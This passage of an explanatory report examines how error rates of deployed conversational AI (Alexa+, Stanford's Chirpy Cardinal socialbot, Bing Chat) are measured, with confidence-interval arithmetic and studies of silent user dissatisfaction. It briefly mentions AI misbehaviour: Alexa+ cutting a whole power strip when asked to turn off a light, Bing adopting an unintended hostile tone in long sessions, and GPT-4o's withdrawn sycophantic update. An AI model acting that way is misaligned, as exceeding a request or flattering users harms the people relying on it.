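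Amazon then widened the release slowly. It opened Alexa+ to anyone in the US with an Echo speaker in December 2025 (Fortune, 2025) and to all Canadians in June 2026, according to Quintet's (2026) *Amazon Just Opened Alexa+ to All Canadians*. By July it was in early access in eight other countries, according to Amazon's updated launch page (Amazon, 2025), and Japan joined at the end of October. That same week, Amazon (2026) announced that hundreds of millions of customers were using "the new Alexa experiences" and talking to Alexa two to three times as much. Those figures measure use, which may have risen because people enjoy talking to the assistant or because they have to repeat their requests.

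### What users found

Some reviewers liked Alexa+. Del Rey (2025), in *Is a 'pretty good' Alexa+ good enough to pull off a comeback*, judged it to be roughly "pretty good". *Alexa+ Is the Upgrade Amazon's Assistant Desperately Needed*, a Consumer Reports review based on use from October 2025, found it much better than the old Alexa, especially at understanding a five-year-old. But Alexa+ also gave the wrong day for a snowstorm. When the reviewer ordered an Uber, it got both addresses wrong, although it recited the correct home address when asked.

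Others found that Alexa+ had become worse at what the old Alexa did well. In August 2025 the reviewer in The Star's *Alexa got an AI brain transplant. How smart is it now?* (2025) asked it to cancel an alarm, which the old Alexa had done hundreds of times, and got no response. Tangermann's *Amazon's New AI-Powered Alexa Is a Half-Working Mess* reports that a reviewer for The Verge waited up to 15 seconds for some responses and was told that a two-day theme park ticket cost $42 a day, when the two-day pass was $122. In November 2026 the reviewer in mobiFlip's *Ich habe Alexa+ getestet und nach einer Woche entnervt wieder abgeschaltet* (2026) gave up after a week, complaining that Amazon had ruined the part that used to work.

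Amazon employees were also testing Alexa+, and in October 2025 more than 6,400 of them belonged to an internal channel for trying unreleased features. Business Insider's *Alexa 'killed my fish'* reports that when one of them asked Alexa+ to turn off a light, it turned off the whole power strip, including an aquarium filter, which killed a fish. Amazon replied that the public had a different version and that the "overwhelming majority" of customer feedback was positive.

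The only count comes from the technology reviewer David Pogue, who gave Alexa+ 135 tasks in the summer of 2026 and reported in *Alexa+ is a buggy embarrassment* that it got about half of them right. It was good at general questions and calendars but bad at music, doorbell video and even shopping on Amazon. Amazon replied that most customers were not having this experience, which may well be true. Many of Pogue's tasks came from Amazon's own list of things to try, and a household that mostly sets timers would see fewer failures.

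### What Amazon has published

In its launch-day post, Amazon acknowledged that language models often answer the same question differently and "sometimes even hallucinate". Its remedy was to ground answers in news from the Associated Press, Reuters and more than 200 other outlets. The post contains no test results.

Tran's talk in December 2025 gave more detail about the engineering. To carry out a request, the model first picks one of many specialised components, which Amazon calls experts, then picks a function within it, then fills in the details, such as which light. An error at any step spoils the result. Tran also described fixes that caused new problems. Telling the model which lights a home contains made it better at controlling lights but worse at playing music. Adding worked examples to fix bugs improved accuracy at first and then lowered it. Tran said that booking tickets or turning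 on lights has "got to work all the time", but gave no error rate in the talk.

*Evaluating AI agents*, from Amazon's cloud division AWS, describes how the company tests some of its other assistants, for shopping, customer service and sellers. The measures include hallucination, whether the assistant chose the right tool and whether it achieved everything the customer wanted. AWS also recommends human audits and continued checking after release. The advice is sensible, but AWS doesn't report how well any assistant did or what score would have been enough.

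So the public has no figures against which to check Amazon's phrase "close to zero". Suppose Amazon meant an error in fewer than one conversation in 1,000. That is a lenient reading, since a person who talks to Alexa+ several times a day would still hit an error within a year or so. What would Amazon have needed to do to show that its error rate was this low?

### Three thousand conversations without an error

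Pogue's test is a useful start. If a share p̂ of n independent trials succeeds, the usual 95% confidence interval, the range of true rates reasonably compatible with that result, is

p̂ ± 1.96 √(p̂(1 − p̂)/n)

Alexa+ got half of 135 tasks right, which gives a success rate of 50% plus or minus 8.4 points, or roughly 42% to 58%. That is precise enough to show that Alexa+ was far from perfect on tasks of this sort. The interval accounts for chance but not for Pogue's choice of tasks.

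The formula fails when a test finds no errors. Then the error rate in the sample is 0, the square root is 0 too, and the interval shrinks to a single point, as if ten faultless conversations proved perfection. Another way round is to ask how bad the system could be and still produce a clean test. If the true error rate is p, one conversation is clean with probability 1 − p, and n independent conversations are all clean with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the value of p at which such luck has only a 5% chance:

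(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3.0. For small p, ln(1 − p) is very nearly −p, so

p ≈ 3/n

By the statistical rule of three, the true error rate could still be 3% after 100 error-free conversations. To show that the rate is below 1 in 1,000, Amazon would need about 3,000 error-free conversations. A system that errs in an average of 1 in 1,000 conversations would still get through a test of 1,000 without an error 37% of the time.

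One error changes the calculation. The bound is now the value of p at which one error or none has a 5% chance:

(1 − p)ⁿ + np(1 − p)ⁿ⁻¹ = 0.05

For large n the solution is about 4.74/n. Further errors raise the numerator again.

| Errors found | Upper bound | After 3,000 conversations | Conversations needed to show less than 1 in 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.00/n | 1.0 in 1,000 | 3,000 |
| 1 | 4.74/n | 1.6 in 1,000 | 4,750 |
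| 2 | 6.30/n | 2.1 in 1,000 | 6,300 |
| 3 | 7.75/n | 2.6 in 1,000 | 7,750 |

A team that finds one error in 3,000 conversations may be tempted to run another 1,750 and apply the second row. If it decides this only after seeing the error, it has two chances to pass, and a system with a true error rate of 1 in 1,000 passes about 7.6% of the time instead of 5%. The team should set the test size and the permitted number of errors beforehand.

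A good system can also fail the test. One that errs once in 10,000 conversations, a tenth of the rate the standard allows, still has a 26% chance of making at least one error in 3,000. A larger test that permits a few errors is less likely to reject such a system.

Finch and colleagues' error labels cost about $5 per conversation, so labeling 3,000 would cost about $15,000, which is hardly an obstacle for Amazon. Showing an error rate below 1 in 100,000 would take 300,000 error-free conversations and about $1.5 million, again for a single version of the software. Given what Tran said about repairs, a result from before the latest repair is weak evidence about the version after it.

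The rule also holds only if raters agree on what counts as an error and notice every one. If they catch only a third of errors, as the LLM judge did in the library example, finding none in 3,000 conversations supports a bound of 3 in 1,000. To support a bound of 1 in 1,000, the team needs to find none in 9,000.

A low average error rate can also hide a higher rate on one topic. If 150 of the 3,000 conversations concern medicines, the upper bound on the error rate for medicines is 3/150, or 2%. An operator particularly concerned about health answers, or about commands that cut the power to something, has to sample thousands of each.

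### Errors per reply and errors per conversation

All of this counted conversations. If a team counts replies instead, and each is wrong with probability p independently of the others, then k replies are all correct with probability (1 − p)ᵏ, and the chance of at least one error is

1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

With p = 1% and k = 10, the chance of at least one error in a conversation is 1 − 0.904, or 9.6%. For fewer than 1 in 1,000 ten-reply conversations to contain an error, the error rate per reply has to be about 1 in 10,000.

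The same formula applies to the steps within one request. If Alexa+ needs five correct decisions to book a table and makes each one correctly 99% of the time, 4.9% of bookings go wrong. The formula also applies to a household's requests over time. A family that makes 20 requests a day, with an error rate of 1 in 1,000, has a 45% chance of at least one error in a month.

However, replies within a conversation are not independent. When Pogue tried to order food from a restaurant and chose Grubhub, Alexa+ told him four more times that the restaurant was on both Grubhub and Uber Eats. It also repeatedly failed to play a Dave Brubeck recording, and kept failing at music requests until he worked out that it had misread his Spotify subscription. In each case, a tally would count several wrong replies, though there was only one fault.

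The intraclass correlation r measures how strongly errors cluster within conversations, from 0 when replies are independent to 1 when each conversation is entirely right or entirely wrong. Suppose 1% of replies are wrong and r is 0.3. If one reply in a conversation is wrong, each other reply in it has about a 31% chance of being wrong (0.01 + 0.3 × 0.99), instead of 1%.

Clustering makes a count of replies less informative, and the loss is easy to derive. Let each reply have variance σ². The total number of errors in m independent replies has variance mσ². If the replies are correlated, each of the m(m − 1) ordered pairs adds rσ², so the variance becomes

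mσ² + m(m − 1)rσ² = mσ²[1 + (m − 1)r]

The factor 1 + (m − 1)r is the design effect. With five replies per conversation and r = 0.3, it is 1 + 4 × 0.3 = 2.2. A team that checks 3,000 replies from 600 conversations therefore gets about as much information as it would from 3,000/2.2, or 1,364, independent replies. If it finds no errors, its upper bound on the error rate is roughly 2.2 in 1,000 replies, more than double the 1 in 1,000 that the rule of three gives for 3,000 independent replies. The team cannot estimate r from a sample without errors, so it has to use an estimate from earlier rounds of testing that found some.

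When errors cluster, the same number of wrong replies affects fewer people. If 1% of replies are wrong, 9.6% of ten-reply conversations contain an error when errors are independent, but only 1% do when errors always come together. The safest procedure is to count each conversation once, as right or wrong, and apply the rule of three to conversations, whatever r is. Even then, if a team collects 50 conversations from each of 60 testers, errors can cluster by tester, because each tester has the same accent, lamps and Spotify account in every conversation.

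### A small rate at Alexa's volume

A former senior member of the Alexa team told the Financial Times that invented answers could occur "large numbers of times per day" at Amazon's scale. In the same article, Prasad said the services connected to Alexa receive "billions" of requests a week. Amazon has not published the number for Alexa+. If it were one billion a week, or about 143 million a day, an error rate of 1 in 1,000 requests would mean 143,000 errors a day, and 1 in a million would mean 143.

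When Amazon launched Alexa+ in Japan, it said customers there had spoken with Alexa nearly 30 billion times in three years (*生成AI搭載の次世代パーソナルアシスタント「Alexa+」国内で提供開始！*, 2026). That is about 27 million interactions a day, all with the older Alexa. An error in one of every 1,000 interactions would mean about 27,000 errors a day in Japan alone.

Most of these errors would be minor, such as playing the wrong song, but a few would kill someone's fish or do worse harm, and a pass mark should treat the two kinds differently. On the first assumption, showing that the error rate is low enough for one error a day would take about 430 million requests without an error, which is three days of use by all users. No test before release can be that large. Once the error rate is low enough, the only way to measure it is to keep sampling live conversations and have people check them.

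### Getting it right every time

People ask a voice assistant for the same few things daily, so they care whether it succeeds every time. τ-bench, a test that Yao and colleagues introduced in 2024, measures this consistency. Steel explains that a language model plays a customer of a shop or an airline, the assistant has to carry out the customer's request, and software checks whether the database ends in the correct state. The assistant attempts each task several times, and the score pass^k is the chance that it succeeds in all k attempts.

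If an assistant succeeds 90% of the time on every task, its pass^8 is 0.9⁸, or 43%, which is the lowest possible value for a 90% average. An assistant that always succeeds on nine tasks in ten and always fails on the tenth has the same average but a pass^8 of 90%. Its owner soon learns which tasks it can do and which it can't.

In 2024 Yao and colleagues found that the best assistants, built on models such as GPT-4o, completed fewer than half the tasks. In the shop, pass^8, the chance of completing a task in all eight attempts, was below 25%. By August 2026 the top score in the shop was 91.9% per attempt, for Claude Opus 4.6, according to AnotherWrapper's *tau-bench Retail*. At that rate, pass^8 could be as low as 51%. On the harder successor, τ³-bench, the best of four models had reached 72.9% by June, according to LLM Stats.

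CAR-bench, which tests assistants for drivers, reports how often a model succeeds on repeated attempts at the same task. In the organisers' 2026 baselines, in CAR-bench's *Dev Set Leaderboard*, Claude Opus 4.6 succeeded on 67% of single attempts and completed 58% of tasks three times in a row. If every task had been equally hard, it would have completed only 30% of them three times in a row, so most of its failures were on tasks it could not do at all. GPT-5.2 did slightly better on single attempts (68%) but worse on three in a row (53%), so a team choosing a model for a car or a kitchen might reasonably prefer Opus 4.6. On the tasks designed to provoke hallucination, Opus 4.6 succeeded on all three attempts 48% of the time and GPT-5 60%. Newer models probably do better, but these error rates are far from "close to zero".

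Steel warns against comparing these scores closely because entrants use different instructions and numbers of attempts. In December 2025 Princeton researchers withdrew one set of airline results because the assistant's instructions contained examples from the test, according to Princeton's *TAU-bench Airline*. A company can make the same mistake by fixing bugs against a list of test questions and then testing again with the same list.

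Repetition also finds errors that a single attempt misses. A reviewer for Notebookcheck heard from Alexa+ that Lake Neufeld in Austria was only a few metres deep, and doubted it because people dive there. When the reviewer asked again in the Alexa app to get a screenshot as proof, the answer was correct every time.

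## Chirpy Cardinal: a generated-reply chatbot with real Alexa users

Amazon has not published an error count for Alexa+, but in 2021 two Stanford researchers published one for Chirpy Cardinal, an earlier chatbot that talked to Alexa users. Stanford had entered it in the third Alexa Prize, an Amazon competition for university teams building socialbots, or chatbots for small talk. From December 2019 to June 2020, Alexa users in the United States could say "let's chat" and reach one of the competing bots at random. They talked for as long as they liked, and Alexa then asked them to rate the conversation from 1 to 5.

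Chirpy finished second with an average rating of 3.6. Half of its conversations ended within 2 minutes 16 seconds, though one in ten lasted nearly 13 minutes or more. Its language model, GPT-2-medium, dates from 2019 and is tiny by current standards, so its error rates are out of date. But the Stanford team described in unusual detail how they controlled the model, what still went wrong, and how users reacted.

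### A language model inside a hand-built system

*Neural Generation Meets Real People* (Paranjape, See and colleagues, 2020) describes Chirpy as a system of more than a dozen modules. On each turn, Alexa's speech recognition transcribed the user's words, and each module could offer a reply with a priority level. A simple rule picked the reply with the highest priority. Many of the modules were largely scripted. The film module followed a dialogue written by people, and the opinion module drew on 1,012 reasons for liking or disliking things, which the team had picked by hand from 900,000 tweets. Another module recognised requests for medical, legal or financial advice and told the user that the bot could not answer.

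Most of the generated conversation came from a module called Neural Chat, which asked people about everyday topics such as their weekend plans, family and food. Chirpy also used generated replies when no other module had a response, and to retell Wikipedia passages in a conversational style, which sometimes introduced factual errors. The team had hoped to answer users' questions about news stories too, but internal testing showed that the software often picked an irrelevant passage when the article held no answer, and the team did not have time to fix this.

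### Twenty candidates for each reply

A Neural Chat discussion opened with a scripted question, such as what the user had eaten for dinner. After that, the module produced each reply in four steps:

1. GPT-2 read the discussion so far and generated 20 candidate replies. The temperature was 0.7, and the program drew each token only from the likeliest ones that together made up 90% of the probability, which kept out the oddest choices.
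2. The module discarded candidates containing a three-word sequence that had already come up.
3. It kept only candidates with a question in them, because users had been unsure what to say when the bot gave them no direction.
4. It sent the longest remaining candidate, since longer replies tended to be more interesting.

If fewer than a third of the 20 candidates contained a question, the module treated this as a sign of the model's uncertainty about how to continue. It then sent a reply without a question and let another module take over. The module also ended the discussion when hand-written patterns matched a complaint, such as "you already said that".

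None of these steps checked whether a reply was true or made sense. The main protection against nonsense was to end Neural Chat discussions early, after an average of 2.75 bot replies. The team had tried longer discussions and found that after a few turns the model often said something that derailed the conversation.

At first only team members tested new versions, and bugs kept reaching the public. The team then began sending between 10% and 50% of live users to a new version before releasing it to everyone. Each week a different team member also read conversations to look for problems. Paranjape and colleagues credit the partial releases with protecting the bot's ratings, but they don't give a pass mark for new versions.

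### One annotator and a hundred replies

See and Manning collected 393,841 exchanges from Neural Chat (*Understanding and predicting user dissatisfaction in a neural generative chatbot*, 2021). Each contained the conversation so far, one generated reply and the user's response. Privacy rules allowed only team members to read the exchanges, so the researchers could not hire crowdworkers. One expert annotator labelled 100 randomly chosen replies without seeing how the users had responded.

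The annotator found at least one error in 53 of the 100 replies. Some of these errors were hardly the model's fault. In 22 of the 100 cases, the annotator could not tell what the user had meant, often because of background noise or faulty speech recognition (one transcript has a user going to "cost coat", presumably Costco). In 12 cases, the user had already expressed dissatisfaction and the hand-written patterns had missed it. Without these two groups, which overlapped, 69 replies remained, and 46.4% of them contained an error.

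| Error in the generated reply | All 100 replies | 69 replies to clear users who were not already dissatisfied |
|---|---|---|
| Ignores what the user said | 20% | 14.5% |
| Hallucination | 17% | 10.1% |
| Logical error | 15% | 17.4% |
| Asks for something the user has already said | 12% | 15.9% |
| Unclear | 12% | 7.2% |
| Repeats the bot's earlier words or question | 6% | 4.3% |
| Insulting | 1% | 1.4% |
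| At least one of these | 53% | 46.4% |

The hallucinations were often guesses at what an unclear user might have said. In one example, the bot asks about lunch, the user says only "well i", and the bot asks what kind of sandwich it was. In an example of a logical error, a user plans to visit grandma and the bot says it is sorry to hear that. If errors were independent, two replies in a row would both be error-free only 22% of the time.

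By the formula used for Alexa+, a sample of 100 puts the true error rate between 43% and 63%. The interval for the 69 clearer cases is 35% to 58%. That interval is wide, but even its lower end means that the model often failed, and labelling another thousand replies would hardly have changed what the team needed to do. A sample of 100 is much less useful for estimating rare errors. One insulting reply in 100 is compatible with a true rate from about 0.03% to 5.4%, or roughly 100 to 21,000 insults across all 393,841 exchanges.

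The interval also doesn't account for possible error in the annotator's judgement. A second annotator labelled 122 of the study's replies, most of which had met with some kind of dissatisfaction. Agreement on whether a reply contained any error was 0.45 by Scott's pi, which corrects for chance much as Krippendorff's alpha does. That corresponds to disagreement on about one reply in five. Pi was 0.68 when both annotators found the user clear and only 0.08 when at least one did not.

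Agreement was particularly poor for logical errors, at 0.27 even when the user was clear, yet these were the most common errors among the 69 clearer cases. People can reasonably disagree, for example, about whether it is strange to ask if a user's mother is a nurse just because the user called her cool. Another annotator could therefore have arrived at a figure well away from 46.4%. Having a second annotator label all 100 replies would have taken little work and would have shown how much the two figures differed.

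### Errors that drew no complaint

Users expressed dissatisfaction immediately after only 8 of the 53 faulty replies, or 15%. See and Manning defined dissatisfaction broadly, to include asking what the bot meant, criticising it, swearing at it, trying to change the subject and asking to stop. With so few cases, the true share could be anywhere from about 8% to 27%, but most errors clearly drew no immediate complaint.

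Across the whole collection, the researchers' software detected dissatisfaction in 11.6% of users' responses, so people were not much more likely to express it after an error than after any other reply. The comparison is rough, because the 11.6% comes from software and the rate after errors comes from 53 cases labelled by hand. But a developer who read only the complaints would have missed most of the errors, and some of the complaints would have been about replies with nothing obviously wrong. For example, when the bot asked users what they were up to that day, some wondered whether it was spying on them.

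Other users were patient. When the bot did not seem to know what cleaning a room involved, one explained that you pick things up and put them away. Logical errors were very common but did not significantly predict any kind of dissatisfaction. Users may be more tolerant in small talk because the bot's mistakes have few consequences. In other settings, users may not object because they don't know the answer is wrong.

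The star ratings were not much help either, because users rated the whole conversation and only part of it was generated. Paranjape and colleagues found that, among the modules for general conversation, those with more scripted content were associated with higher ratings. A user who enjoyed the scripted part about films might give the bot a 4 despite two nonsensical replies about dinner. The ratings also differed little among the leading bots, with Chirpy within 0.1 of the highest-rated ones. Chirpy averaged 3.6 with errors in about half of its generated replies, and it could probably have had the same average with a quite different error rate.

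### Repetition and people's patience

To find out which errors annoyed people most, See and Manning gathered and labelled another 100 exchanges for each of eight kinds of dissatisfaction. They then used logistic regression to estimate how much each error raised the odds of each kind, holding the other errors constant. Repetition predicted six of the eight kinds of dissatisfaction, more than any other error. After a repetitive reply, the odds that a user would ask to end the conversation were about 3.8 times as high.

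The researchers ran 72 such tests, one for each pairing of a problem with a kind of dissatisfaction, and about four would look significant by chance. Some of the six results for repetition are weak enough that they may be due to chance. The links to ending the conversation, changing the subject and offensive language are much stronger.

Users rarely complained explicitly about repetition. The software found such complaints in 0.03% of responses, while the annotator found repetition in 6% of replies. If both figures are right, users made about one explicit complaint for every 200 repetitive replies, though the 6% could be as low as 2%, which would make it one in 75. An operator who searched the logs for "you already said that" would therefore conclude that the bot hardly ever repeated itself, even though repetition was driving people away.

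The filter missed some reworded repetition. For example, "What are your plans today?" followed by "What will you do?" repeats no three-word sequence. The filter also did not check what the user had said, so it could not stop the bot from asking whether someone had a sister just after they said they had played with her.

Abigail See had already studied repetition in a controlled experiment with paid crowdworkers. For *What makes a good conversation?* (2019), See, Roller and colleagues made 28 versions of a small-talk model, varying how much it repeated itself, how many questions it asked, how specific its words were and how closely it kept to what the other person had just said. More than 100 crowdworkers tested each version. Each typed back and forth with the bot for six turns, then answered eight questions about it, including how much they had enjoyed the conversation, how repetitive the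 bot was and how natural its English was. Most answers were on a scale from 1 to 4.

To reduce repetition, the researchers lowered the model's score for any word that would complete a two-word sequence from one of the bot's earlier replies, which made the model less likely to choose that word. Without this penalty, 47% of the two-word sequences in the bot's replies were repeats, compared with 5% in conversations between people. With a strong penalty, the share fell below 1%. The average enjoyment rating rose from 2.35 to 2.95, while conversations between people were rated 3.31. The bot matched people's rating on the question about repetition.

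Fluency also rose, from 3.23 to 3.73, although the penalty did not change the model's grammar. The crowdworkers may have found repetition unnatural, so a fluency score can partly measure repetition. See and colleagues concluded that repetition was by far the biggest limit on the quality of simple models of this type. They changed one property at a time, so their evidence that repetition itself lowers people's opinion of a bot is stronger than Chirpy's. Chirpy's repetitive replies may have tended to occur in conversations that were already going badly.

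The penalty also made the model ask fewer questions, because ordinary questions reuse sequences such as "do you" and "what is". A version set to ask a question in every reply did so only 80% of the time. The researchers fixed this by letting the model write its candidates freely and applying the penalty only when choosing among them.

### What the crowdworkers had missed

The same experiment was misleading about how often a bot should ask questions. Crowdworkers enjoyed the conversation most when about 66% of the bot's replies contained a question, more than twice the human share of 29%. Even when 99.5% of its replies contained one, only 11.9% of crowdworkers judged that it asked too many. See and colleagues warned in a footnote that people might be less tolerant of so many questions in real life.

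Chirpy later asked a question in nearly every generated reply, and according to the Stanford AI Lab's summary of the project, users complained that it asked too many. When the team tried fewer questions, users took more control of the conversation. The crowdworkers had agreed to spend six turns getting to know a stranger, so a bot that kept asking questions made their job easier, but Alexa users had not agreed to any such task.

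The typed test could not have revealed some other problems. Crowdworkers' messages had no speech recognition errors, whereas about a fifth of Chirpy's users were unintelligible even to a human reading the transcript. No crowdworker tried to make the bot play music, as some Alexa users did. The Stanford AI Lab estimates that more than 10% of conversations with Chirpy contained profanity or offensive language, some of it from people who wanted to see how the bot would respond. Crowdworkers also had to complete all six turns, so the study could not measure how soon a bad reply would have made them leave.

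The crowdworkers gave one of the less repetitive versions of the 2019 bot an average of 3.68 out of 4 for making sense, close to the 3.84 for people. These scores cannot be compared directly with Chirpy's results, because Chirpy used a different model and Stanford's annotator examined single replies, while the crowdworkers gave one overall score. Even so, a developer who saw 3.68 would hardly expect errors in half the replies after release. A team building a spoken assistant could bring its test results closer to its performance after release by testing on recordings from real homes, with the television on and children interrupting.

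### Choosing replies by predicted dissatisfaction

See and Manning used the nearly 400,000 responses from Chirpy's users to train a second model, which estimated from a conversation and a candidate reply how likely the user was to express dissatisfaction next. Software labelled each response for training by comparing it with 3,240 that a person had labelled. The system could then pick the reply with the lowest predicted dissatisfaction from the 20 candidates.

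The predictions were poor. Their correlation with the software's labels was 0.30, on a scale where 1 is perfect, and they had no detectable relation to whether a reply contained an error. The model had mainly learned that people who have already complained tend to complain again, which doesn't help in choosing among 20 replies to the same person. But it had also learned that some of the bot's habits annoyed people. For instance, "What happened?" tended to annoy them more than "Did you have fun?"

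An expert compared the model's choice with one picked at random from the other 19 candidates, without knowing which was which. The test covered 270 discussions, all with users who were clear and not already dissatisfied. The expert preferred the model's choice in 125 discussions (46.3%) and the random one in 96 (35.6%), and had no preference in the rest. The paper gives a p-value of 0.03, meaning that a result like this would occur 3% of the time if the two were equally good. That figure fits a test that looks only for an improvement. A test that also allows for the model's choices being worse gives a p-value of about 0.06.

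This is modest evidence that complaints contain useful information. It does not show that the model would have improved Chirpy, because the live bot sent the longest candidate that contained a question, not a random one. The team had not added the model to Chirpy when the Stanford AI Lab summarised the work.

Later researchers also had mixed results with this sort of feedback. *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues* (Liu, Zhang and Choi, 2025) studied logs of typed conversations with more capable models. In 109 hand-labelled conversations, more than half of users' later messages contained some feedback, such as a correction or a rewording of the request, but rarely praise. Liu, Zhang and Choi had a stronger model use the feedback to rewrite replies that users had been unhappy with, then trained on the rewritten replies. This helped on short test questions but not on longer, more complex ones.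 Praise was even less reliable as a guide, because some users were praising the model for complying with requests it should have refused.

### Silence in more recent chat logs

Newer models make far fewer mistakes than GPT-2, but people still often say nothing when one occurs. *Invisible Failures in Human-AI Interactions* (Potts and Sudhof, 2026) examined 100,000 English conversations from WildChat, a collection of chats that people let researchers publish in return for free access to ChatGPT in 2023 and 2024. Claude Opus 4.6 labelled 63% of the conversations as containing a failure. Of those, 79% had no sign from the user that anything was wrong, 9% had mixed signs, and only 12% had a plainly visible failure.

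The 79% overstates how often people keep quiet when they could object, because in most WildChat conversations the user sends one message and leaves. When Potts and Sudhof looked only at conversations with more than one user message, the share of failures without any sign fell to 50%. The failures also include plausible answers to a slightly different question from the one the user had in mind, and people may reasonably disagree about whether those are failures.

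No person checked the labels on all these conversations, so they depend on how well a language model recognises failure. When Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 worked from the same short report on each conversation, also written by language models, they agreed with a kappa of 0.84 on whether the conversation had failed and whether the failure was visible. When each read the conversation itself, kappa was 0.62. Two models can also make the same mistakes, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement with people would be.

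To see whether the findings still applied, the researchers gave 2,000 of the opening messages to four newer models, including GPT-5.4 and Opus 4.6 itself. The failure rate fell from 41.7% to under 10%. Most of the remaining failures were again invisible, but this means little because the test ended with the model's answer, before any user could react. The lower failure rate is more useful, but it covers only first replies, and the errors that ended many of Chirpy's discussions came later.

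*Human–AI Collaboration at Scale* (Shao, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) gives a more encouraging picture of users. It also used a language model to label conversations, in this case 249,834 from Claude.ai in April and May 2026. About half (49.7%) contained friction, meaning that the collaboration ran into difficulty, whether the AI or the user had caused it. Users tried to fix the problem in 78.7% of those conversations. People who bring their own work to a chatbot evidently push back, probably much more than Chirpy's users did over small talk. But this kind of labelling misses users who believe a wrong answer and leave satisfied, because nothing in the conversation shows that anything went wrong.

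In interviews for *Feedback by Design* (2026), several inexperienced users had not known that they could give a chatbot feedback, and they commonly gave up when a conversation went wrong. More experienced users often started a new conversation or switched to another chatbot. In the original chatbot's logs, both responses would look like a conversation that had ended.

Dissatisfaction is hard to detect from what users write, even when they have reported it. In *Beyond Fluent Responses*, Saito, Numaya and colleagues (2026) used 107 conversations in which ChatGPT users had marked the replies that dissatisfied them. The task was to identify which user messages followed those replies, based on what the users wrote. On a measure where random guessing scores 17.8% and perfect detection 100%, the best methods reached about 33%, and GPT-5.1 reached 26% when it saw only the user's message. Apparently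 many people who are unhappy with a reply just type their next request. The collection is small, but it avoids relying on outsiders to guess how users felt.

Some current speech models still get stuck on a word during long conversations, according to *Why Full-Duplex Speech Models Collapse in Long Conversations* (2026), but text models can now repeat themselves in ways that comparing words would not catch. *Discourse Diversity in Multi-Turn Empathic Dialogue* (2026) examines 322 conversations in which people sought emotional support from models such as GPT-4, and measures how often a tactic in one reply recurs in the next. A chatbot that validates the user's feelings in every reply, but in different words, would score high on this measure and still pass Chirpy's filter. Users were somewhat less willing to return to chatbots that reused their tactics more (a correlation of −0.29). The models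 are old and the link is weak, but it is consistent with the Alexa results, where people seldom objected to repetition but were more likely to leave after it.

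## Bing Chat and GPT-4o: faults found after release

Microsoft and OpenAI have each published an account of what their own tests missed, which companies rarely do. Microsoft's appeared in February 2023, a week after it opened the chatbot in its Bing search engine to outside testers. OpenAI's appeared in May 2025, after it withdrew an update to GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT. Both companies had good ratings from users at the time, but wider use revealed the faults within days.

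### Bing Chat and the fifteenth question

The new Bing summarised web search results and let people chat about them (Microsoft, 2023). Microsoft first gave it to a selected group in more than 169 countries. After seven days, the company reported in *The new Bing & Edge – Learning from our first week* that 71% of testers' ratings of the generated answers were thumbs up. It also reported that in sessions of 15 or more questions, Bing could become repetitive or be provoked into replying in a tone Microsoft had not intended.

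Microsoft gave two explanations for Bing Chat's faults. Very long sessions could confuse the model about which question it was answering, and the model sometimes copied the user's tone. The company thought most people would never see the second problem because it took a lot of prompting. But some testers had chatted for two hours, and Kevin Roose, a columnist at the New York Times, wrote that his conversation with Bing had unsettled him so much that he could not sleep, according to GeekWire.

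Soon afterwards, in *The new Bing & Edge – Updates to Chat*, Microsoft limited each session to five turns, each made up of a question and its reply, and each person to 50 turns a day. After the fifth turn the user had to start a new topic, and the software cleared the old conversation. Microsoft justified the limits with usage data showing that the vast majority of testers found what they wanted within five turns and that only about 1% of chats had 50 or more messages.

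The cap kept users away from the conversation lengths at which the model misbehaved, but it did not repair the model. Many users disliked it, and Microsoft acknowledged their requests for longer chats when it raised the limits to six exchanges a session and 60 a day. A later Microsoft update described two additions, a counter and a choice of three tones from "Precise" to "Creative". Microsoft raised the daily limit to 100 on 24 February, then raised the limits to ten exchanges a session and 120 a day on 8 March, according to Digital Trends (2023). When Microsoft's Yusuf Mehdi announced the March increase, he cited steady engineering progress on "quality of experience" but no error rate measured at ten exchanges. The gradual increase was sensible, but an outsider cannot tell what Bing had to achieve before each step.

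### How earlier replies shape later ones

A language model bases each reply on the whole conversation so far, including its own earlier replies. By the sixteenth question, the conversation contains fifteen earlier questions and fifteen replies, and since chatbots usually write more than their users, most of that text is the chatbot's own. A wrong guess in the fourth reply is still part of the text the model works from, and if the last few replies were sulky, the next one is likely to be sulky too.

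A test made of short conversations doesn't show how the model behaves in long ones, however many conversations it contains. Suppose Microsoft had collected 3,000 conversations of five exchanges without an error. By the rule of three, fewer than about 1 in 1,000 conversations of that length would go wrong, but the result would put no limit on the error rate at the sixteenth question. Sampling real conversations at random is not much better. If 1% of chats have 50 or more messages, a random sample of 100 has a 37% chance of containing none that long. A team that wanted 300 such chats would have to draw about 30,000, unless it deliberately selected long ones.

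Speech models show the effect most clearly because they can talk for an hour without a break. *Why Full-Duplex Speech Models Collapse in Long Conversations* tests five models that listen and speak at the same time. The researchers played each model 40 recordings of one side of a human conversation, each up to an hour long. They also ran 40 live sessions of up to 20 minutes with a language model as the partner. Every model either broke down or ran out of room for the conversation. In one example, the model was coherent at first, kept repeating "you go back to your normal life" after six minutes, fell silent after nine, and was talking gibberish by the thirteenth minute. Earlier tests of such models had covered a single turn or a few rounds.

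The researchers traced gibberish and repetition in two of the models to separate causes. Both models keep only the latest four minutes or so of conversation. When that store fills up, the software discards the oldest entries, starting with the first, which appears to have been present in every training example. Keeping that entry eliminated the gibberish in every run. Repetition had more to do with the models' own recent words. The more times the researchers inserted the word "purple", which had not come up before, the more often the models said it in the next 20 seconds. When the researchers kept the first entry and penalised recent words, the share of runs with repetition fell from 90% to 2.5% in one model and from 65% to zero in the other. Long silences still occurred in nearly half of the first model's runs.

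The first cause may not apply to text chatbots, because they do not generate words while they listen. The second probably does, since earlier research on written text had also found that repeated content makes further repetition more likely. The second cause would explain why Bing became repetitive in long sessions, though Microsoft did not publish its own analysis.

### One task spread over several messages

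Chatbots can go wrong even in short conversations. For *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation* (Laban, Hayashi and colleagues, 2025), researchers took 600 tasks that models usually do well when they receive all the details at once, and split each into pieces. In one school arithmetic problem, Jay can make 20 snowballs an hour, two melt every 15 minutes, and he wants 60. In the split version, a simulated user first asks how long Jay will need to get ready, then gives one more fact in each message. A model that answers when it knows only that Jay makes 20 an hour and wants 60 will say three hours. Once it learns that eight melt every hour, it has to replace that answer with the correct one, five hours.

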